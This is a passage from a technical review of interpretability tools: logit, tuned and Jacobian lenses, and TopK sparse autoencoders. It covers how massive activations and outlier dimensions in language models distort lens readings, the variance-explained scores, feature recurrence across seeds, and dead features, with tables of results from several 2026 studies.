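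A rare extreme value in one coordinate can dominate the measured similarity between two layers. Suppose two layers of width 5,120 have a similarity of 1, and each has independent coordinates of variance 1. Adding 3,000 to one coordinate of the second layer, at one token in every 2,048, raises that coordinate's variance to about 4,400 and lowers the similarity to 0.03. The two dimensions in Pythia-12B could therefore be massive activations at a few tokens, outlier dimensions in the strict sense, or a mixture.

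The tuned lens adds a learned matrix and a learned constant vector for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell x+b_\ell)$$

Belrose's team kept the model fixed and trained a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ so that the lens's predictions matched the model's final ones. The vector $b_\ell$ can supply the average output of the blocks the lens skips, and $A_\ell$ can translate between the directions used at layer $\ell$ and those used at the final layer. The new lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and lower perplexity throughout.

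$b_\ell$ can subtract an outlier that has the same value at every token, but a massive activation is harder to correct. Subtracting 3,000 at every position would correct the first token but distort the rest, so $A_\ell$ has to shrink the whole coordinate instead. Training does little to encourage this if the spike occurs only once in each passage of 2,048 tokens, the length the team used. A low average perplexity therefore does not show that the tuned lens works at the first token.

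A tuned lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers too. Lenses transferred less well from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction. This would make sense if the lenses had learned to offset values that the earlier layers lack.

### Comparing lenses in 2026

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared the raw and tuned lenses in Pythia-2.8B, Qwen-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B on prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". In larger Llama and Qwen models, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 2B, the raw lens had almost zero accuracy through the first 70 to 80% of the layers, then improved sharply. The RMSNorm denominator in these models cannot explain this, because it scales every logit equally and Billa scored only the top-ranked token. Mamba and RWKV, which don't use softmax attention, showed the same late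 rise.

The tuned lens moved the rise 2 to 5 layers earlier. On the geography questions, it raised accuracy at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B from 26.0% to 69.8%. But the raw lens was better at finding the layer where adding a vector to the residual stream steers the model's answer. It identified the best layer, or one almost as good, for four of five types of question, while the tuned lens did so for only one.

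Billa also reports that the raw lens becomes less accurate at the last layer. The tuned lens removed this drop in Qwen but not in Gemma 2, which Billa interprets as a sign that Gemma's final layer has a different structure. For Pythia, Billa reports in the main text that the tuned lens removed the drop, but describes its effect as neutral in the appendix.

The drop in Gemma may be a measurement error. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out, the logit lens at the last layer returns the model's own output. Its accuracy there should equal the model's, but for Gemma 2 2B Billa reports 28.0% against 60.1% on geography and 57.3% against 65.7% on arithmetic. One possible cause is that some software libraries return the last vector after the final normalization. Applying the layer again gives

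$$\mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))=\frac{g\odot g\odot x}{\mathrm{RMS}(g\odot x)}$$

so every gain counts twice and the ranking of tokens can change.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared both lenses with a new one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their Jacobian lens replaces the later layers with a matrix $J_\ell$, the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final residual stream at the same and later positions:

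$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell=W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(J_\ell x_\ell)$$

In roughly the first third of the model, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readings. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the logit lens there, but almost entirely because of its constant $b_\ell$. Its matrix was close to the identity, so it would leave any massive activation nearly unchanged.

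In the middle layers, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was "red", it showed "red" early on, while the Jacobian lens first showed the intermediate step "Mars". The logit lens also showed "Mars", but only in later layers. All three lenses agreed in the last few layers.

The Jacobian lens recovered intermediate steps best, mostly because it includes effects on later tokens rather than because it corrects distortions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that versions limited to the current token only mildly outperform the logit lens.

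The Jacobian lens probably does not remove a massive activation either. Because of normalization, the output of the block that cancels the spike barely depends on the spike's exact size, so the derivative does not capture the cancellation. The residual connection passes the spike on unchanged, and the final normalization still divides by a scale that the spike dominates.

The code released by Gurnee's team skips the first 16 positions when it computes $J_\ell$. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that it does so because these positions act as attention sinks with unusual statistics. Gurnee's team found in tests that leaving out the first several tokens did not meaningfully improve the lens. This result is about how to build the lens and doesn't establish whether its readings at those tokens are reliable.

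### Checks for lens users

Reporting the root mean square next to each reading shows where low confidence may come from the normalization denominator. Averages over positions should leave out the first token and any others with massive activations. If the lens gives a nearly uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens at the first position, the loss there is about 10.8. If that loss would otherwise be 3, the increase adds 0.12 to the average loss over a 64-token passage, but only 0.004 over 2,048 tokens.

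Another check is to set the extreme coordinates to their mean and apply the lens again. For experiments on the model, Belrose and colleagues recommend the mean instead of zero, since the model may never encounter zero there. The choice of mean matters for the lens. Mingjie Sun's team replaced massive activations with their averages over texts, which were almost the same huge values, so this replacement would leave the lens as distorted as before. If a coordinate is 3,000 at one position and 1 at the other 2,047, averaging over all positions gives about 2.5, which restores the content to almost 5 logits. The replacement should be made only in the copy that goes to the lens, because the model itself may need the spike.

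This check does not expose a constant outlier dimension, because the dimension's mean is as large as its usual value. Researchers can expose one by keeping only the outlier coordinates after normalization and listing the tokens that get the highest logits, as Macocco and colleagues did. Another useful check is whether the lens reproduces the model's own output at the last layer.

Nobody seems to have published logit-lens readings compared across matched runs, or readings from GPT-2 without LayerNorm. The models that Baroni and colleagues converted would be useful for testing this because their constant divisor prevents a spike from shrinking the other coordinates in the lens. Vemula's two-stream models come close to a matched test, since their output matrix receives only the answer stream. At 160 million parameters, Vemula found that the largest coordinate in that stream was 13 times the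 median and about three times as large at the first token as on average. The published results compare activation sizes but don't include the logit-lens predictions from those activations.

A comparison that included post-norm models would need a different lens for them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* builds one for a chess-playing network by deleting the later blocks' outputs but keeping the later normalization layers, without their biases. Each of those layers still applies its gain, so a coordinate with a gain of 1.1 in 20 later layers would grow 6.7-fold relative to one with a gain of 1. A difference between pre-norm and post-norm readings could therefore come from the lenses.

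## 2024 to 2026: how massive activations distort sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders usually work directly on the residual stream, where a massive activation has its full size. The logit lens, by contrast, normalizes a token's vector before decoding it, which limits how large a spike can be. Because an autoencoder's training loss also squares every error, a few tokens with spikes can strongly affect which features it learns and the scores researchers use to judge it.

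### The TopK autoencoder and its scores

Many recent autoencoders use a design called TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI scaled up to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

The encoder computes a score for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score $z_j$ by that feature's direction $d_j$, a vector of length 1, and adds the results to a learned offset *b*. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$.

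Earlier autoencoders kept every positive score and added a penalty $\lambda\sum_j z_j$ to the loss, which pushed most scores to zero. Gao's team dropped the penalty because it also shrinks scores that should be large and because *k* directly sets the number of active features.

Researchers judge an autoencoder mainly by three measures:

- The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error divided by the variance of the activations, $\mathbb E\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2/\,\mathbb E\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2$, where μ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0.01 means that the autoencoder explains 99% of the variance.
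- Downstream loss is the language model's loss when $\hat x$ replaces $x$ and the remaining layers run as usual.
- A feature's importance is the further rise in that loss when a researcher sets the feature's score to zero.

### An easy token with a bad reconstruction

In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the first token's vector was more than ten times as long as the vectors at other positions, except in the earliest layers and the last one. Relative to its size, this vector was by far the easiest to reconstruct. But in the layers where it was that long, replacing it with its reconstruction raised the loss at the first position significantly more than at other positions.

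The earlier example of a vector with one entry of 3,000 and 767 entries of size 1 shows how both can be true. An autoencoder that reproduces the spike and misses everything else has a relative squared error of

$$\frac{767}{3000^2+767}\approx 0.0085\%$$

Small errors in reconstructing the spike can also matter. Gao's team suggested that the large value serves later tokens and that the model may subtract it near the end. If the autoencoder returns 2,970 instead of 3,000, the relative squared error is only 0.01%, but if a late block then subtracts 3,000, the remaining error of 30 is larger than the combined norm of all the other entries, which is 27.7.

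The team had divided every vector by its length before training. This stops long vectors from counting more than short ones, but it does not change the proportions within a vector, so the spike still accounts for nearly all of the first token's squared length.

Their dictionaries also contained an early sign of a second problem. In the GPT-2 autoencoders they inspected by hand, the third most frequently active feature always activated at the first position, but it also activated weakly and without apparent meaning at many other tokens. The dictionary held another feature pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction, which the team suspected cancels the unwanted activity.

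### How a few tokens come to dominate the variance

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied these effects in ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. They trained TopK autoencoders on the output of each model's middle block, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text in pieces of at most 128 tokens. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the stream had coordinates, with *k* = 64. For most models, they repeated the training with five random seeds.

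In these middle layers, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of all variance. This direction is PC1, the first principal component, along which activations vary most. Massive activations can produce such a direction even if they are rare. If a share *p* of tokens has a spike of size *S* in one coordinate and the other tokens have a value near zero there, the coordinate's variance is about

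$$p(1-p)S^2$$

In Delisle and Tan's data, 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens had unusually long vectors. With *p* = 0.014 and *S* = 3,000, the variance of the coordinate with the spike is about 124,000. If the other 767 coordinates each have a variance of 1, the spike accounts for 99.4% of the total variance.

Measurements support this account. In Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between a token's position along PC1 and the length of its vector was above 0.999. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh, which roughly matches when a massive activation is written and later cancelled. In untrained copies of the model, PC1's share was never much above 5%.

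### Why the reported error is too small

Let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1 and $w_1$ its share of the variance. The reconstruction error $e=x-\hat x$ has a part along $v_1$ and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it, so

$$\lVert e\rVert^2=(v_1\cdot e)^2+\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2$$

Averaging over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

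Here "content" is Delisle and Tan's name for all the variance outside PC1. Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because an error there is so costly in training. The first term is then close to zero, and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888, so a reconstruction of PC1 alone, with no content, would explain 99.89% of the variance. The true content error is therefore about 1/0.00112, or 893, times the reported error. The autoencoder left only 0.037% of the variance unexplained but missed 33% of the content.

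| Model | PC1's share of variance | Reported error | Content error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

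Ranking the autoencoders by reported error gives the wrong order. Qwen's has the lowest reported error in the table and Gemma 2 9B's has the highest, but Qwen's has the largest content error.

### Why the most important features do not recur

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations but with different random starting weights learn partly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features had a close counterpart in a second run on Llama 3 8B. Delisle and Tan used a looser test, counting a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any direction in the other autoencoder's dictionary, whereas Paulo and Belrose also compared the encoder weights.

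The features that matter most to the model recurred less often across runs than features in general. In GPT-2, 47% of all features had a counterpart in another run, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones did. Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models gave similar results.

The cause is that many different sets of features can rebuild PC1 exactly. Suppose an activation is $x=a\,v_1$. Choose any unit vector *u* at right angles to $v_1$, and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and define two features:

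$$d_+=\cos\theta\,v_1+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad d_-=\cos\theta\,v_1-\sin\theta\,u$$

The parts along *u* cancel when the features have equal scores, so

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_++d_-)=a\,v_1$$

The reconstruction is perfect whatever *u* and θ are. If another training run uses a vector *u*′ at right angles to *u*, each of its features has a cosine similarity of cos²θ with each feature from the first run. At 60 degrees this is 0.25, far below the threshold of 0.7. A single feature pointing along $v_1$ would work equally well, but TopK limits only the number of active features, so it does not favor one large aligned feature over several partly aligned ones.

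The same cancellation makes these features look important. With *a* = 3,000 and θ = 60 degrees, both scores are 3,000. Removing $d_-$ leaves

$$3000\,d_+=1500\,v_1+2598\,u$$

Half of the PC1 component is gone, and an error of 2,598 appears in a direction where the activation originally had no component. Removing both features would cause no error along *u*.

Delisle and Tan tested whether this explains the damage by removing only the part of each feature's contribution that lies outside PC1. For the 50 most important features in GPT-2, this reproduced 97.5% of the increase in loss, even though it left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In the nine models they tested this way, the figure ranged from 71% in Llama-3.1-8B to 107% in Gemma 2 9B. The high importance scores therefore come mostly from broken cancellations and are weak evidence that the features represent anything the model uses.

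The team calls the partly aligned features tiles. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen dictionaries were at least partly aligned with PC1, which left almost no capacity for the token's other content.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that even when individual features differ between runs, the subspaces they span are largely the same. This holds only weakly for the features most aligned with PC1 in GPT-2. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, those features scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for random subspaces of the same size. The derivation predicts this weak agreement if the directions *u* differ between runs.

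### Removing PC1 or excluding aligned features

Delisle and Tan's main repair subtracts PC1 from each centred activation before the autoencoder receives it, and adds it back afterwards:

$$x_\perp=(x-\mu)-\big(v_1\cdot(x-\mu)\big)v_1,\qquad \hat x=\mu+\mathrm{SAE}(x_\perp)+\big(v_1\cdot(x-\mu)\big)v_1$$

The language model still receives the large value, which it may depend on, but the autoencoder does not have to reconstruct PC1. A simpler alternative is to keep the existing dictionary and exclude features from the importance ranking if their squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. The table shows the share of the top 50 features that recur.

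| Model | All features, any importance | Top 50, standard | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, PC1 removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

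Excluding features requires no extra training and drops at most 4% of the dictionary, but it leaves the reconstruction as poor as before. Removing PC1 requires training a new autoencoder and keeping one extra number per token. It lowered Qwen's content error by 34% and reduced the damage from inserting the reconstruction by 44%. Elsewhere the content error fell by only 1% to 5%. An autoencoder with 63 features plus PC1 kept 99.4% of Qwen's improvement, so the extra number is not the main reason for it.

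Neither repair makes the full dictionary much more stable. Across the ten models, between 44% and 68% of all features recurred with either method. Massive activations therefore explain the strange behaviour of the top-ranked features, but not most of the seed dependence that Paulo and Belrose found.

Better recurrence also did not always mean more understandable features. The team had one language model describe each top feature and another predict from the description where the feature would fire. Removing PC1 raised the prediction score in Pythia-1.4B from 0.55, barely above the chance level of 0.5, to 0.73, but lowered it in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.84 to 0.74.

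A steering test gave clearer support. The researchers chose five of the top 50 features and changed their scores to make a model switch between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard ranking, but it worked in 32% of cases after they excluded aligned features and in 38% after they removed PC1 before training. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was about 64% with each of the three methods.

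### Adding a magnitude penalty

The older penalty on scores resolves the ambiguity. Since every feature direction has length 1, the scores in an exact reconstruction must satisfy

$$\sum_j z_j\ge\lVert x\rVert$$

with equality only if every active feature points along *x*. The pair of features at 60 degrees needs a total score of 6,000 to rebuild a vector of length 3,000, while one aligned feature needs only 3,000. Autoencoders trained with the penalty instead of TopK shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 features in all eight models that Delisle and Tan compared.

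Adding a penalty of $0.3\sum_j z_j$ to GPT-2's TopK autoencoder raised the recurrence of its top 50 features across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while content error and the number of active features changed by less than 1%. The penalty also increased the number of partly aligned features from 65 to about 1,300, but most of them now recurred in other runs.

The right penalty strength is hard to choose. In another GPT-2 experiment with somewhat different training settings, the same penalty left only 53 features that ever fired, and the autoencoder explained none of the content. Starting one feature along PC1 without a penalty was safer and raised recurrence from 5.5% to 68%, but increased content error from 14.9% to 16.5%.

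### Dropping the first position

If massive activations occur only at the first token, leaving out that token should remove the problem. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share of the variance without it.

| Model | All positions | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with start-of-text marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without the marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
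| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

This works for GPT-2, and for Llama if every text begins with the usual marker. It fails for Qwen and Pythia, probably because they also have massive activations at later tokens, such as the periods and line breaks that Shangwen Sun and colleagues describe. Very few such tokens would be enough to cause the failure, since in the earlier calculation a spike of 3,000 at one token in 1,000 would still account for 92% of the variance.

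Researchers do not need a new autoencoder for GPT-2, because leaving the first position out of the importance ranking raised the recurrence of the standard dictionary's top 50 features from 5.5% to 70%. But a study that omits first tokens cannot show what the model does at that position.

### Normalizing or filtering the training data

Gao's per-token normalization gives every vector the same length, so rare tokens can no longer dominate the total variance. If 1.4% of tokens share a spike, they contribute only about 1.4% of the variance. For OpenAI's published GPT-2 autoencoder, the content error is 1.03 times the reported error when both are measured on normalized vectors, but 10.9 times when both are measured on the original vectors.

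Normalization makes the score less misleading but does not necessarily produce a better autoencoder. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders with several kinds of preprocessing, then reversed the preprocessing and compared the results on the original activations.

| Preprocessing | GPT-2: content error | GPT-2: loss | Qwen-2.5-7B: content error | Qwen-2.5-7B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted only | 13.7% | 4.11 | 32.3% | 2.50 |
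| PC1 removed, same number of coefficients | 13.4% | 4.12 | 20.2% | 2.47 |
| Each token's mean and length normalized | 13.8% | 4.13 | 47.4% | 2.66 |
| Very long vectors left out of training | 7,687% | 5.32 | 25,329% | 2.87 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 4.14 | 19.6% | 2.46 |

Per-token normalization made little difference in GPT-2 and was harmful in Qwen, probably because normalizing a vector with a spike shrinks its ordinary entries almost to zero, so reconstructing them barely reduces the autoencoder's loss. Reversing the normalization then multiplies any error by the vector's large original length.

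An autoencoder trained without long vectors fails badly on them, as the fourth row shows. On ordinary tokens, it did about as well as the others in GPT-2, but in Qwen its content error was 34%, compared with 28% for the standard autoencoder. The developers of Qwen Scope, a published set of autoencoders for Qwen models, also filtered out very long vectors. On text that includes such vectors, one of these autoencoders had an error larger than the total variance.

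Whitening rescales the principal components to make their variances more nearly equal. It gave Qwen the lowest content error, slightly lower than removing PC1 did. But it also penalized errors along PC1 less, and Qwen's total error rose to 2.4 times the standard value.

### Constant outlier dimensions and dead features

All of Delisle and Tan's autoencoders subtracted the mean activation, but this did not prevent the PC1 problem because a massive activation hardly affects the mean. A spike of 3,000 at 1.4% of tokens gives its coordinate a mean of only 42, with a standard deviation of about 350. By contrast, an outlier dimension that has nearly the same large value at every token adds a lot to the mean and little to the variance.

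In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) linked outlier dimensions to dead features, which never fire on any input and so waste space in the autoencoder's dictionary. With the same settings, almost no features died in an autoencoder for GPT-2, but 72% died in one for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

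Before training, a feature with encoder weights $w_i$ has the score

$$w_i\cdot x=w_i\cdot\mu+w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token. If the mean μ is very long, a feature that points away from it has a strongly negative score on every input, and a feature that points towards it is always active, so only features nearly at right angles to the mean respond to the content of the input.

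The team measures this imbalance by $\gamma=\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where σ holds the standard deviations of the coordinates. For random weights, the constant term is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation proportional to $\lVert\mu\rVert$. The varying term has a standard deviation proportional to $\lVert\sigma\rVert$, and in a sample of 100,000 tokens its largest value is about 4.26 standard deviations above zero. A feature is dead if even this value cannot make its score positive, which happens with probability

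$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.001% for γ = 1, 30% for γ = 8 and 39% for γ = 15, and it approaches 50%. TopK kills more features, because a positive score must also be among the *k* largest. Across 454 layers from language, image, protein and genome models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with deaths from negative scores and 0.89 with deaths from losing the TopK competition.

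Training can slowly revive these features by moving the offset *b* towards the mean. On artificial data with γ of at least 30, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. Setting *b* to the mean at the start (mean-centring) avoids the delay. It cut the initial share of dead features from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3, a protein model. For ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred dictionary four times as large captured 73.

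The benefit for language models is small, since Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead features on all the language models in their suite. Mean-centring also failed on Evo1, a genome model in which four principal components hold 99% of the variance, so TopK could select only features aligned with those components. Whitening eliminated the dead features.

### Scoring features by direction

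In an ordinary autoencoder, a feature's score is an inner product, so doubling the length of a vector doubles every score. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is the wrong measure for models that normalize the stream before each block. They replace it with

$$s_i=e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\cos(x_c,w_i)+b_{\text{enc},i}$$

where $x_c$ is the centred activation and *a* and *b* are learned numbers. If *a* is 1, the score is an ordinary inner product up to a constant factor. If *a* is 0, only the direction matters.

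They trained both kinds of autoencoder on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens. Both explained about 77% of the variance. The researchers then tested how well the best single feature could sort texts in eight classification tasks, such as recognizing a language. Accuracy was 66.7% with the ordinary score, 80.8% with the new one, and 81.3% when every feature had its own *a*. When all features shared one *a*, its learned value was about 0.26, which makes the score much closer to a measure of pure direction than to an inner product.

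According to Naihin and Stambler, the ordinary dictionary wasted most of its features on detecting long vectors. Features with no counterpart in the cosine-scored dictionary had 86% of their activity on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. In a separate test, the researchers adjusted the loss to give long and short vectors equal influence. This closed at most 7% of the accuracy gap, which suggests that the competition for TopK places matters more than the size of the gradients.

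They report that the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions of the longest quarter of vectors were 9.5 times as long as the originals. If this applied to every token in that quarter, the average squared error would be at least $0.25\times 8.5^2\approx 18$ times the total variance, so the autoencoder could not also explain 77% of the variance. The two figures probably cover different tokens or use different definitions.

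The advantage was smaller in Gemma 2 2B, at 3.4 percentage points, and disappeared in the deep layers of Pythia and Falcon models, which use LayerNorm. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm's mean subtraction preserves information about the input vector's length. This is unlikely, because LayerNorm, like RMSNorm, gives the same output when its input is multiplied by a positive constant.

Cosine scoring does not remove the problem with variance explained either. The autoencoder still minimizes squared error on the full vector, so reconstructing PC1 well can hide a large content error.

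### Gemma 2 and the missing matched runs

The two Gemma 2 models had the lowest PC1 shares of the ten, and their most important features recurred more often than the average feature. They also use sandwich norm, which shrank massive activations in Shangwen Sun's training runs. Sandwich norm may not be the reason for the Gemma 2 results, however, because these models also differ from the others in their training data, tokenizer and much else. The smallest Pythia model uses pre-norm, and its top 50 features also recurred slightly more often than its features overall (47.5% against 47.0%). PC1's share also depends heavily on the input. Within the same model, Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 77% to 9% when Delisle and Tan left out the start-of-text marker.

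A proper test would train autoencoders on two language models that differ only in normalization or only in the optimizer, but no such study appears to exist. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of models trained with Muon, Adam and SGD, using corrupted inputs, linear classifiers and fine-tuning rather than autoencoders.

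The nearest evidence comes from DINOv2, an image model in which a few patches have massive activations. Delisle and Tan redirected the output of 50 neurons to an added token, which removed most of the extreme values from the image patches without retraining the model. PC1's share of the variance fell from 96% to 4%. The reported error became a reliable measure of content error, which went from 26 times the reported error to 1.03 times. But the dictionary did not improve. Content error rose from 34% to 43%, and the share of features that recurred in another run fell from 29% to 14%.

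The GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues converted, along with their controls, already provide suitable pairs for language models. Heimersheim suggested in 2024 that removing LayerNorm would help researchers use sparse dictionaries to trace how a model's parts interact. The converted models lack the long first-token vector, so PC1 should hold far less of the variance in them than in the controls. Researchers would also need to compare the dictionaries on later tokens to see whether the change in normalization affects anything besides the spike.
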